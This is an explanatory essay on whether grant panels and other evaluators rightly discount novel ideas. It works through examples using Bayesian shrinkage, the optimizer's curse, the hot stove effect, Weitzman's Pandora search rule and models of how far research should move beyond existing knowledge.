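# Novelty Penalties: Rational Discounting or Bias?

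## What a novelty penalty is and when it would be a mistake

A novelty penalty is the amount by which a novel idea scores lower than a conventional idea that is similar in other measured respects. Novelty means how far an idea departs from what already exists, and researchers measure it in different ways. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) uses the share of keyword pairs in a grant's publications that first appeared together in the medical literature within the previous three years. A penalty can arise wherever people, such as grant panels, journal editors and investors, have to choose among ideas before anyone knows how they will turn out. Critics think the penalty shows that evaluators are prejudiced against the unfamiliar and so lose some of the best ideas. Defenders answer that novel ideas fail more often than conventional ones, and that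 an evaluator who ignored this would be doing the job badly.

Two hypothetical grant applications come before a review panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. One would test a known drug mechanism in a closely related disease. The other proposes that the disease has a cause nobody has looked at before. The reviewers think the two questions matter equally, both teams are strong and the pilot data look equally clean. They give the conventional application a 2 and the novel one a 4 on NIH's nine-point scale, where 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor (*Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications*, 2025).

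Whether the panel made a mistake depends on facts outside the two applications, such as the base rate, which is the share of ideas of a given kind that succeed. Suppose 30 in 100 conventional applications lead to something useful, and 15 in 100 novel ones do. If a success is worth the same in both groups, the novel application starts with half the expected value (the worth of each possible outcome times its probability, added up), so a lower score is correct. If a novel success is worth three times as much, the novel application starts with the higher expected value and should have had the better score.

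A novelty penalty is a calibrated discount if it equals the true difference in expected value. A panel errs to the extent that it marks novel work down by more or less than that difference.

### Four sources of the gap

The panel may have marked the novel application down because novel ideas are worth less on average, even if the reviewers found no fault in the application itself.

They may also have trusted the evidence less. Pilot data from a method that hundreds of laboratories use are more informative than equally clean data from a method devised last year. When evidence is unreliable, a careful reviewer gives it less weight and the base rate more, an adjustment known as shrinkage. Shrinkage does not always hurt the novel idea. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, model an employer who judges workers from two groups, and the model also applies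 to ideas. If the employer would reject an average worker, unreliable evidence hurts the applicant, who needs strong evidence to be hired. If the employer would hire an average worker, unreliable evidence helps. Grant panels would normally reject an average application. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a 2015 success rate of 16.1% for new applications for NIH's main type of grant.

Another possibility is that reviewers dislike uncertainty. Risk aversion is a preference for a surer outcome over an uncertain one with the same or a higher expected value. Ambiguity aversion is the avoidance of options whose probabilities are unknown, beyond what their expected value justifies. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, illustrate the difference with two proposals that a reviewer gives a 20% chance of success each. One relies on a method that has worked in about 20% of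 past cases. The reviewer has no evidence about the other and guesses 20%. If success would be equally valuable for both, the expected values and the risks are the same, yet most people would prefer the proposal with the known odds.

Whether acting on such a preference is a mistake depends on whose money is at stake. A scientist with one laboratory to keep open has good reason to fear failure. A large public funder holds many projects whose outcomes are mostly independent, so it can absorb failures that would ruin an individual. Azoulay and Greenblatt make this point but add that officials answer to politicians who may want steady success. A cautious panel could therefore protect its officials while serving the public badly.

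Finally, the reviewers may have misjudged how often novel ideas succeed. A stereotype can exaggerate a real difference. Bohren and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that Florida has a larger share of old people than the rest of the country and concludes that most Floridians are old. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that novel ideas fail more often can come to think that nearly all of them fail. Reviewers can also be wrong because they don't know which ideas scientists choose to submit. If scientists expect a rough reception for unusual work, they may submit only their strongest unusual ideas, and a panel that applies the base rate for all novel ideas to this selected group will penalize it too much. Experience may not correct the error, since a panel rarely learns what a rejected idea would have produced.

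### An estimate and a decision

The 2 and the 4 are also hard to interpret because an estimate of value concerns only what a project is likely to yield. A decision to fund or continue the project also depends on the budget, the competing projects, how much the funder minds failure, and whether a cheap trial could settle the matter before the larger sum is spent. A funder can have a low estimate of an idea's value and still be right to pay for a small test of it.

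At NIH, reviewers give each application a single overall impact score, which NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, describes as the main basis for a funding decision. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* defines the score as reviewers' assessment of the "likelihood for the project to exert a sustained, powerful influence" on its field, which combines the probability of an effect with its size. Since January 2025, most research applications have also received separate scores for importance ("Should it be done?") and for rigor and feasibility ("Can it be done well?"). This helps, but reviewers still combine the considerations in their heads to reach the overall score.

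Franzoni and Stephan would have a formula do that last step instead of the reviewers. Each reviewer rates the value of the intended outcome, say from 0 to 100, and separately estimates the probability of reaching it, and the formula multiplies the two. (Reviewers do the same for any secondary finding they think possible.) Suppose the conventional application has a value of 40 and a probability of 0.6, and the novel one a value of 80 and a probability of 0.3. Both have an expected value of 24, but the standard deviation is about 20 for the conventional application and about 37 for the novel one. The funder can then choose a ranking rule openly. A programme for risky research could rank by expected value alone and treat the two as equal, while an ordinary programme could also consider the spread and favour the surer project. With a single score, nobody can tell whether the reviewers have already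 marked down the riskier project. If they have, a funder who then applies its own caution counts the risk twice.

This protocol would best separate an estimate from a decision, but it is least usable on the most novel ideas because it needs reviewers who know enough to give meaningful probabilities. Franzoni and Stephan accept that for some exploratory work no such reviewer exists. They would have panels flag those proposals and handle them separately, for instance by releasing money in stages.

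### Taste, accurate belief and inaccurate belief

Economists have asked a similar question about why employers and banks treat otherwise identical people from different groups differently. They usually distinguish taste-based from statistical discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, the employer dislikes dealing with a group and holds its members to a higher standard. In statistical discrimination, the employer has no such dislike but correctly believes that the group differs in productivity or in how informative its test results are. Bohren and colleagues add inaccurate statistical discrimination, in which the employer holds everyone to the same standard but has a false belief about the group.

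A novelty penalty is taste-based when an evaluator demands more expected value from a novel idea than from a conventional one. It is statistical and accurate when the evaluator discounts novel ideas only as much as their expected value warrants. It is statistical and inaccurate when the evaluator wants only the most valuable ideas but misjudges which ones those are.

The three can look exactly alike from outside. The following example uses numbers with which Bohren and colleagues illustrate their model, with their two groups of workers standing for conventional and novel ideas. Conventional ideas have an average value of 5 and novel ones 4.5, and the evaluator sees a noisy test result for each idea. The evaluator requires a conventional idea to have an expected value of at least 6, which takes a test result of at least 6.25. For novel ideas, the evaluator requires a test result of at least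 6.75. Each of the first three evaluators in the table below would set these two test thresholds. The last row applies the same formula to an evaluator with correct beliefs and one bar for all ideas.

| Evaluator | Believed average of novel ideas | Bar for novel ideas | Test result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, no distaste | 3 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Correct belief, some distaste | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.75 |
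| Belief that novel ideas are just as good, more distaste | 5 | 6.4 | 6.75 |
| Correct belief, no distaste | 4.5 | 6 | 6.375 |

Only an eighth of a point of the half-point gap matches the true difference between the groups. An analyst who knew the true averages, and assumed the evaluator did too, would attribute the rest to distaste. That would be wrong for the evaluator in the top row. The remedies also differ, because accurate figures should correct a false belief but will do little for an evaluator who dislikes novel ideas.

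The analogy is imperfect because a person's group is usually irrelevant to the work, whereas novelty is part of an idea's content and can bear directly on its worth. People can also complain that statistical discrimination against them is unfair even when it is accurate, while with an idea only the author might have such a complaint. "Taste" in the model is only the height of the bar an idea must clear. It covers risk aversion and ambiguity aversion as well as plain dislike of the strange, so a finding of taste would not show which of these is at work.

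### Novelty and risk

Much of the argument about novel ideas is really about risky ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt use risk to mean uncertainty about whether a project can be brought to fruition. Novelty is how much an idea differs from earlier ones, and a project can have either novelty or risk without the other.

Their example of novelty without much risk is the work of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in 1984 that a bacterium, *H. pylori*, causes stomach ulcers. Medical opinion blamed stress and acid, and many colleagues were skeptical. But the idea was simple to test. Marshall and Warren identified the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that it caused gastritis. The main risk was that nobody would believe them. By contrast, other scientists thought Judah Folkman's early findings on angiogenesis, the growth of new blood vessels, and its role in cancer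 were highly uncertain and technically hard to build on, and for more than a decade few of them tried. By the time they did, follow-up work may no longer have counted as novel, though it had been risky all along.

Continuing an old line of research can also be risky. Franzoni and Stephan cite James Allison, who kept working on an antibody that acts against cancer through the immune system when other immune approaches had disappointed and drug companies had lost interest. He later shared a Nobel Prize. In the slides *Funding risky research* (2023), Franzoni notes that many lines of research are risky because they have already failed many times.

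The distinction between novelty and risk affects how large a fair discount should be. A panel that uses novelty as a stand-in for risk will mark down an idea like Marshall and Warren's, which a cheap experiment could settle, and may let through a familiar idea with a poor record. The distinction also matters for research, because evidence that panels penalize risk does not show that they penalize novelty, or the reverse.

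### Telling the explanations apart

Scores alone, however many there are, cannot show why novel work is rated lower. Bohren and colleagues prove that, in their model, each of four causes can produce any given gap by itself: distaste, a lower believed average, a different believed spread, or a different believed reliability of the evidence. A lower acceptance rate for novel work is even weaker evidence. *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions* (2019) proves that even impartial editorial procedures disadvantage less prominent research programmes, as a purely statistical effect. New programmes usually begin with little prominence.

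Researchers studying hiring avoid part of the problem by sending employers identical CVs under different names. This is harder with ideas, because a researcher cannot easily make a proposal more novel without changing its feasibility or importance. Another approach is the outcome test, which compares how accepted novel and conventional ideas turn out. With good enough data, it can rule out a calibrated discount, but it cannot show whether the excess penalty comes from distaste or false belief.

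To separate those, researchers can ask evaluators how often they think ideas of this kind succeed, how much they think a success is worth, and how far they trust the pilot data. Researchers can then infer the bar an evaluator is applying from these beliefs and the evaluator's decisions, and check the beliefs against real outcomes. People may find such questions hard to answer, particularly the ones about spread and reliability.

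Researchers can also vary the amount of evidence. If a panel sees one pilot result for some proposals and five results of the same kind for others, its prior beliefs should matter less as the results accumulate, while the effect of any higher bar for novel ideas should persist. The extra results have to be of the same kind because an evaluator may find one kind of evidence more informative for conventional ideas and another more informative for novel ones.

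A further step is to give evaluators the true base rates and see whether their scores change. Evaluators who were merely misinformed should adjust, while those who were using pessimism to hide dislike probably will not. This works only where a trustworthy base rate exists, and for a really new kind of idea there may be no record from which to estimate one.

Azoulay and Greenblatt propose a test that checks where a penalty on risk is heaviest and needs no access to evaluators' beliefs. When a scientist is new or a field is young, expectations about a project are vague, and trying it has more option value, the added value of being able to test an idea and drop it if it fails. They argue that a sensible funder should then tolerate more risk, so a penalty that grows in these cases looks excessive. The argument assumes that riskier science has larger potential rewards, though they grant that the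 evidence for this is limited. The hiring model adds a complication. When an employer is choosy, vague expectations help an applicant with good results, but unreliable results count against that applicant, and a young field is likely to have both. A heavier penalty there suggests a mistake only if less reliable results don't justify the difference.

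## When a lower estimate for a novel idea is correct

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, determines how much to lower the estimate for a strong proposal whose evidence is unreliable.

The calculation uses the score a reviewer gives an idea and three other numbers. The prior mean is the average worth of ideas of that kind. It serves as a base rate when ideas vary in worth instead of simply succeeding or failing. The prior standard deviation, or prior SD, measures how widely the true worth of such ideas varies around that average. The noise SD measures how far scores typically stray from true worth. In the simplest version, true worth and scoring errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the errors average zero.

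### The formula and an example

A guess about an idea's true worth is plausible if it lies close to both the prior mean and the score. With normal distributions, the best estimate is the value that minimises the sum of two terms. One is its squared distance from the prior mean, divided by the prior variance (the prior SD squared). The other is its squared distance from the score, divided by the noise variance. The sum is smallest where

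(estimate − prior mean) / prior variance = (score − estimate) / noise variance

and solving for the estimate gives

estimate = prior mean + weight × (score − prior mean)

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If scores contain no noise, the weight is 1 and the estimate equals the score. As noise grows, the weight falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the prior mean. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) applies the same formula after correcting for bias. If scores for some kind of idea run high by a known amount, perhaps because its backers oversell it, the evaluator subtracts that amount before shrinking the score towards the prior mean.

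Suppose a conventional idea and a novel one both score 70. Conventional ideas have a prior mean of 50, a prior SD of 10 and a noise SD of 10. The weight on the score is 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5, so the estimate is 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. Novel ideas have the same prior mean and prior SD, but reviewers judge them less reliably, with a noise SD of 20. The weight drops to 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, and the estimate is 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 54. If novel ideas are also worth less on average, with a prior mean of 40, the estimate is 40 + 0.2 × 30 = 46.

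Two ideas with identical scores can therefore deserve estimates 14 points apart. Noise alone would lower the novel idea's estimate by 6 points. The lower average alone would lower it by 5, to 55 with a weight of 0.5. The combined gap is larger than 11 because a panel that trusts the score less must give more weight to the lower average.

### Noise cannot explain a penalty at every score

The same calculation at other scores gives the following estimates.

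| Score | Conventional idea | Novel idea, noisier scores | Novel idea, noisier scores and lower average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 46 | 38 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| 70 | 60 | 54 | 46 |
| 90 | 70 | 58 | 50 |

If a novel idea and a conventional one both score 30, and the novel idea's scores are noisier, a panel should rate the novel idea higher, at 46 against 40, because a bad score from an unreliable test is weak evidence that the idea is bad. Noise therefore lowers the ratings of novel ideas that score above average and raises the ratings of those that score below it, and the two effects cancel over the whole range of ideas. If reviewers mark down novel ideas at every level of quality, noise cannot be the only reason.

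Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, use a similar argument to interpret an experiment with grant reviewers. They reason that reviewers who know less about a subject should give more scattered scores, but not lower ones on average. Their reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, meaning those with many pairs of subject keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. But the study could not rule out that such proposals are worth less on average, which is the case in the last column of the table.

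If novel ideas have noisier scores and a lower average, the correct penalty grows with the score, from 2 points at a score of 30 to 20 points at a score of 90. A penalty that stays the same at every score would suggest that reviewers trust both kinds of score equally but think novel ideas are worse on average, or that they dislike novel ideas. Checking this requires scores for weak proposals as well as strong ones, because noise alone would produce a penalty near a funding line that only one application in six clears.

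### Spread in true worth

Under the formula, wider variation among novel ideas does not justify a discount, though people often say it does. Suppose the true worth of novel ideas has a prior SD of 20, wider than that of conventional ones, and the noise SD is also 20. The weight is 400 / (400 + 400), or 0.5 again. With a prior mean of 50, a novel idea that scores 70 has an estimate of 60, the same as the conventional idea. If the prior SD were 30, the estimate would be about 64, and the panel should rate the novel idea higher.

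The weight a score deserves depends on the spread of true worth relative to the noise. When ideas differ greatly in worth, a high score is more likely to reflect a real difference, even if the scores are rough. A reviewer who objects that nobody can judge a new method accurately has considered the noise but not how much the method's possible uses differ in value. With a prior SD of 20, the panel is still less sure of the novel idea after the review. The SD of its true worth is about 14 points, against 7 for the conventional idea. Whether this uncertainty is a drawback or an advantage depends on what the funder can do next, including whether it can stop a project that is going badly.

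Returns to novel ideas are probably lopsided, with many ideas worth little and a few worth a great deal. If so, the formula shrinks the highest scores too much, because it assumes a normal distribution, in which enormous successes are next to impossible. A panel that used the formula would make its worst errors on exceptional ideas.

### The optimizer's curse

The panel has another reason to distrust a high score when it chooses the best of several ideas. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the option that scores highest tends to be one that was overestimated.

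If two options both have a true value of 0 and the noise in their estimates has an SD of 1, the higher estimate will on average be 0.56 too high. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö calculate that this rises to 1.74 for fifteen equally good options. An online essay, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, gives 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty. These figures are multiples of the noise SD, so in the example above, the highest-rated of three equally good ideas would be overrated by about 8.5 points with a noise SD of 10 and 17 points with a noise SD of 20.

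The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small, gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the noise, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When it equals three, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

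Novel ideas are a problem for a ranking that mixes reliable and unreliable scores. A commenter on the online essay illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. The first box has an exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine have random errors of up to 19 coins in either direction, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Anyone going by the labels would take the box marked 60, but all nine hold 45 coins, so the box marked 50 is the best. If unfamiliar proposals are like the nine boxes, a panel that funds the highest raw scores will fund too many unfamiliar proposals.

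Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking every estimate before ranking, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that the expected disappointment is then zero if the evaluator has the right prior and the right noise. When every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinking changes the predicted value of the winner but not the ranking. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, find something similar in simulated experiments on alternative treatments whose results are equally variable. Corrections better predict how well the winner will do, but the best way to choose it is to take the highest raw average. Shrinkage changes which option wins only when the options differ in their noise or their prior, as novel and conventional ideas may.

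When a panel doesn't know which of its scores are unreliable, a very high score can be a warning. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a 2012 paper by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu on this problem. Suppose the prior has a mean of 50 and an SD of 10, and half of all scores have a noise SD of 10 and the other half 40, with nothing to tell them apart. The best estimate for an idea that scores 70 is 56. For one that scores 90 it is only about 54, because a score that extreme very likely comes from the unreliable half. So a panel may be right to prefer a proposal with a high score to one with an extreme score.

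### Where the prior comes from

Another commenter on the online essay objects that the remedy requires further estimates, of the prior and the noise, and may only hide old mistakes. The objection is fair, but a panel can estimate some of these numbers from its own records. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes the solution as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats each case as a member of a group and uses all the cases together to estimate the group's characteristics.

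A grant panel could estimate the prior variance for novel proposals by having several reviewers score each one independently. Disagreement among reviewers of the same proposal gives the noise variance, and subtracting that from the variance of single scores across proposals leaves the variance in true worth, which is the prior variance. If single scores have an SD of 22.4 and the noise SD is 20, the prior SD is about 10. This method fails if the reviewers share a misconception, because an error common to all of them doesn't show up as disagreement. It also can't supply the prior mean, since reviewers may score a whole category too high or too low. The panel needs outcomes to estimate the mean, and it sees outcomes mostly for the ideas it approved.

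Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The department paid $2.77 billion more than the winning bids, an overrun of about 11%. An overrun can occur even if contractors don't habitually bid too low, because the lowest bid is often the one that most underestimates the work (the optimizer's curse). To separate this selection effect from habitual underbidding, they used 131 projects with a single bidder, where there was no selection among bids. They attributed about 24% of the overrun to habitual underbidding and 67% to selection, and left 9% unexplained. The 24% is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0 to 45%), and the method assumes that a lone bidder errs in the same way as one with rivals. A contractor with no rivals has less reason to bid low, so 24% may be an underestimate.

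In one simulation, six business units repeatedly competed for a company's money. An analyst who looked only at the winning projects would have blamed all the disappointment on inflated forecasts, which actually caused about a third of it. The noisier a unit's forecasts, the more the analyst would have overstated its bias. One unit with unbiased forecasts would have looked like the third-worst exaggerator.

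If novel ideas have noisier scores than conventional ones, those a panel approves on raw scores will fall further short of their scores, and novel ideas could easily get a reputation for being oversold by their advocates. A panel that then subtracts a correction for overselling and also shrinks the scores for noise penalizes novel ideas twice for the same errors.

### When a harsh prior never meets the evidence

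A prior that is too low can also persist because the panel acts on it. Suppose novel ideas are worth 50 on average, the same as conventional ones, with a prior SD of 10 and a noise SD of 20. The panel approves any idea it estimates at 60 or more, and scores have no upper limit. The table compares three panels that differ only in the average value they assume for novel ideas.

| Believed average of novel ideas (true average 50) | Score needed for approval | Share of novel ideas approved |
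|---|---|---|
| 40 | 140 | about 1 in 35,000 |
| 50 | 100 | about 1 in 79 |
| 60 | 60 | about 1 in 3 |

Even the panel with the correct belief approves few novel ideas. It would approve about 1 in 13 conventional ones, although the two kinds are equally good on average.

The two mistaken panels are equally far from the truth, but only the generous one will discover its error. It approves a third of all novel ideas and expects them to be worth about 63 on average, but they turn out to be worth about 55. After a few dozen projects, it will almost certainly notice the shortfall. The harsh panel approves almost nothing, so it has almost no results to learn from.

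Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. They argue that learning from experience is biased against risky and novel alternatives, so an organisation can look timid or resistant to change even if nobody in it is.

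The effect can occur even if a panel keeps trying novel ideas but tries them less after bad results. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, models a learner who tries something twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result was positive but only once more if it was negative. The true average is 0 and single results have an SD of 1. A learner whose first two results average +1 will on average end up at about 0.17, because ten new results dilute the early luck. A learner whose first two results average −1 will on average end up at about −0.67. Early bad luck is as common as good luck but is diluted less, so the final average is −0.14, and 59% of learners finish below zero. The bias in the average grows in proportion to the SD of the results, so it should be worse for kinds of ideas with more variable results. Conventional ideas are partly protected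 because they usually have a long record before any one panel judges them.

Denrell's learner takes a plain average and ignores how few results it rests on. A Bayesian learner, who correctly shrinks that average toward the prior mean, is less prone to pessimism but not free of it. Such learners' beliefs are exactly right on average, but when single results have five times the variance of the true averages, 58% of the learners end up below the prior mean. These pessimists have less data and hold milder, less confident views than the optimists, so the optimistic minority balances them out. If grant panels learned this way, a survey would find most of them somewhat too pessimistic about novel ideas, although each had reasoned correctly from what it saw.

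The field evidence concerns risk more than novelty. Denrell's summary page, *Hot Stove Effect*, describes a study in which managers who had had bad professional experiences held less debt and invested less. It also cites experiments in which people took fewer risks as they gained experience, because they were more likely to have had a bad result that put them off. These findings fit the theory, but the managers may have learned something true about debt. To show that a panel's prior is too harsh, we would need to know how the rejected ideas would have performed.

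A panel can get some of that information by deciding in advance how many novel projects to fund, whatever the early results. Denrell notes that the bias he describes disappears when the number of trials is fixed in advance. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning also reduces it. But the panel will then keep funding some kinds of ideas after the evidence suggests they are poor. Whether the extra knowledge is worth the money depends on how much the trials cost and how many later decisions they can improve.

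## When uncertain payoffs should count in a novel idea's favour

A trial is worth paying for when its result could change what a funder does next. The funder can build on a good result and stop after a bad one, which gives an uncertain idea an advantage that its expected value leaves out. It can therefore be right to try an idea first even when its estimated value is low.

Suppose a funder can adopt only one of two ideas. The safe idea is worth 50 for certain. The novel idea has a 10% chance of being worth 300 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 30. (The 10% is the funder's estimate after any shrinkage.) A funder who must commit today should take the safe idea.

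Now suppose that a test costing 5 would show whether the novel idea works. The funder can run the test, adopt the novel idea if it succeeds, and otherwise go back to the safe one. This plan is worth

0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 70

or 20 more than adopting the safe idea immediately. The extra 20 is option value, and the estimate of 30 is as correct as it was before.

The test is also worth running even if the estimate is far off. Its expected return exceeds its cost as long as the chance of success is above 2%, so a panel that believed the chance was 4% should still run it. If the panel is too optimistic, it loses at most the 5 it spent. A harsh prior therefore does less harm where trials are cheap, provided the panel uses it to decide whether to run a trial and doesn't reject the idea outright.

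Few real tests are conclusive. Suppose this one passes 80% of ideas that work and 10% of ideas that don't. The plan is then worth about 60. If the test passed a third of the ideas that don't work, the plan would be worth 50 and the funder would gain nothing by testing. Evaluators may have to rely on such weak tests for the most novel ideas, because a new method often has no established test.

### Which idea to test first

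*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved the general problem of choosing what to test and when to stop. In its model, a searcher named Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward. She knows the probabilities of the possible rewards in each box and pays a fee to open it. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but can keep only the best reward she finds.

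Weitzman gave each box a number that he called its reservation price, here its reservation value. It is the size of the sure reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking that reward and paying to open the box. For a box that holds R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and costs c to open, the reservation value z satisfies

c = p × (R − z)

because opening the box costs c and, with probability p, improves on the sure reward by R − z. Solving for z gives

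z = R − c / p

For the novel idea, z is 300 − 5 / 0.1 = 250. The safe idea is like a box that is already open, so its value is 50. Weitzman proved that Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value and stop once she holds a reward larger than the reservation value of every box still closed. The novel idea therefore comes first, although its expected value is 20 lower than the safe idea's.

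Bad outcomes don't affect the order in which Pandora tests ideas, because after any result below 250 she looks at what else she has. If a failed novel idea were worth 40 instead of 0, its expected value would rise to 66, but its reservation value would still be 250. The size and probability of the good outcomes do affect the order. The ideas in the table below all have an expected value of 30 and cost 5 to test.

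| Chance of success | Worth if it succeeds | Reservation value | Worth of testing it, with the safe idea as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 50% | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 120 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 10% | 300 | 250 | 70 |
| 1% | 3,000 | 2,500 | 74.5 |

A panel that judged these ideas by expected value would rank all five equally, and a panel that disliked uncertainty would rank them in exactly the wrong order for testing. The last row needs some caution, because people rarely know whether a chance is 1% or 0.1%, and at 0.1% the test would lose money.

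It can be best to test one idea first even when another is cheaper, quicker, less risky and worth more by itself. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and could develop either or both of two technologies, but would use only one. The reliable technology costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The long shot costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, the reliable technology is worth 55.5 by itself and the long shot 19.7. Yet their reservation values are about 56 and 58, so the company should develop the long shot first. If the long shot succeeds, the company doesn't have to pay for the other project.

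The right order gains the company very little here, since the programme is worth 56.3 if it starts with the long shot and 55.9 if it starts with the reliable technology. Losing the reliable technology would also reduce the programme's value more than losing the long shot, leaving it worth only 19.7. Under Weitzman's rule a low-value idea can come first, but how much a funder loses by ignoring the rule depends on the numbers.

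The rule also depends on assumptions that often don't hold for funders. If the company could develop only one technology, it should choose the reliable one. Weitzman notes that a binding deadline or risk aversion would also shift the search towards safer options, and that a cheap, modest project might deserve to go first if it pays something while the search continues. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops the requirement that Pandora open a box before taking it. She can then save the fee by taking a promising box unopened, which may change the order in which she opens boxes and when she stops. A funder takes an unopened box when it gives a full grant without paying for a pilot.

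### Testing many ideas at once

A funder can test several novel ideas at once. If ten ideas each have an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Ten tests cost 50, and with the safe idea as fallback the plan is worth about 163. Testing the same ten one at a time and stopping at the first success would be slower but worth about 180, because the funder would run only six or seven tests on average.

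Each additional test adds less, because one of the others may succeed anyway. With these numbers, the sixteenth simultaneous test is the last worth running.

When ideas vary in worth instead of simply succeeding or failing, the funder cares about the best of the batch. Suppose the worth of ideas is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and an SD of 10 for conventional ideas, and a mean of 40 and an SD of 20 for novel ones. A funder who can try only one idea should choose a conventional one. The best of three conventional ideas is worth 58.5 on average, against 56.9 for the best of three novel ones. With four of each, the best novel idea is worth slightly more on average than the best conventional one, and with ten of each, the averages are 70.8 and 65.4.

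These figures assume that testing shows each idea's true worth. If testing is instead as noisy as in the previous section, with noise SDs of 10 for conventional ideas and 20 for novel ones, the top-scoring idea out of ten has an average true worth of 60.9 in the conventional batch and 61.8 in the novel batch. Most of the novel batch's advantage disappears because a funder benefits from spread only to the extent that it can tell good ideas from bad ones.

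Extreme-value theory, the study of the largest of many draws, extends this reasoning to other distributions. In models of concept testing, where a company tries out several product designs before developing one, the number of designs worth testing depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail. The table compares three shapes.

| Shape of the payoffs | Effect of testing twice as many ideas | Effect on total spending if each test costs half as much |
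|---|---|---|
| Capped, with every value up to the cap equally likely | Halves the remaining distance to the cap | Falls |
| Exponential tail, with very large payoffs rare | Adds a fixed amount to the best payoff | Stays about the same |
| Heavy tail, with payoffs twice as large a quarter as common | Raises the best payoff by about 40% | Roughly doubles |

A company whose tests were getting cheaper would therefore want to compare the earnings of its best past products with those of its ordinary ones. It should spend more on testing if a few products had earned most of the money, and keep the savings if no product could earn much more than the others.

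### How far to go from what is known

In the examples so far, one idea's outcome reveals nothing about another's. In practice, a result usually helps people predict the results of similar ideas, and those predictions get worse as the ideas become less similar.

*Searching for Good Policies* (Callander 2008) models this with elections. Voters know what the current policy produces but have only a rough idea of what other policies would produce. Their uncertainty about a policy, measured as variance, grows in proportion to its distance from the nearest policy already tried. Voters' dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between the outcome and their ideal, so they dislike variance.

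The size of the first experiment follows from a short calculation. Suppose each step away from the current policy is expected to close the gap by 1 and adds 4 to the variance. If the current gap is G and voters move d steps, their expected dissatisfaction is

(G − d)² + 4d

which is smallest at d = G − 2. If the gap is 10, voters should move eight steps at once. If it is 2 or less, they should stay where they are. A small dose of novelty is therefore no safer in principle than a large one, and how much is right depends on how bad the present situation is.

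Callander's voters are impatient and ignore anything an experiment could teach later voters, so option value does not explain their boldness. They typically begin with large changes in one direction, then make smaller ones between policies they have already tried, and finally settle. The policy they settle on is often good, but they can also get stuck with one arbitrarily far from what they want. In *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, Callander (2011) applies the same approach to new products. In *The Risk of Failure*, Callander and Matouschek (2019) model risk-averse agents and find a performance trap in which low performers choose not to experiment and so never learn how to improve.

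Carnehl and Schneider (2024), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, ask how novel a research question should be. They place all questions on a line and assume that neighbouring questions have similar answers. A discovery settles one question and improves people's guesses about those nearby. People act on a guess only if its variance is below a threshold, q, the most uncertainty they will tolerate.

Suppose a scientist answers a question at distance d beyond the edge of current knowledge. The discovery creates a stretch of length d with a known answer at each end. If people could act on every question in that stretch with certainty, it would be worth d. They are still uncertain in the middle, which reduces the value by d²/(6q). Gans (2026), in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, shows that for distances up to 4q the value of the discovery reduces to

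V = d − d² / (6q)

The value of a discovery is highest at d = 3q, where it is 1.5q. It is about 0.83q at d = q and about 1.33q at d = 4q. Beyond 4q, people can no longer act on questions in the middle of the stretch between existing knowledge and the discovery, and the value falls towards q, the value of a discovery too remote to connect with anything. So the most novel question is not the most valuable, even before accounting for the chance of failure.

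The chance of failure further discourages researchers from choosing novel questions. In the model, a researcher looks for an answer within a range around her best guess, and a wider range takes more effort to search. The cost of reaching a given chance of success rises in proportion to the variance. Carnehl and Schneider find that researchers working beyond the edge of existing knowledge choose questions less novel than 3q and fail more often than would be best for society. Between two known answers, however, a more novel question can sometimes carry a lower risk of failure, because moving away from one answer brings the researcher closer to the other.

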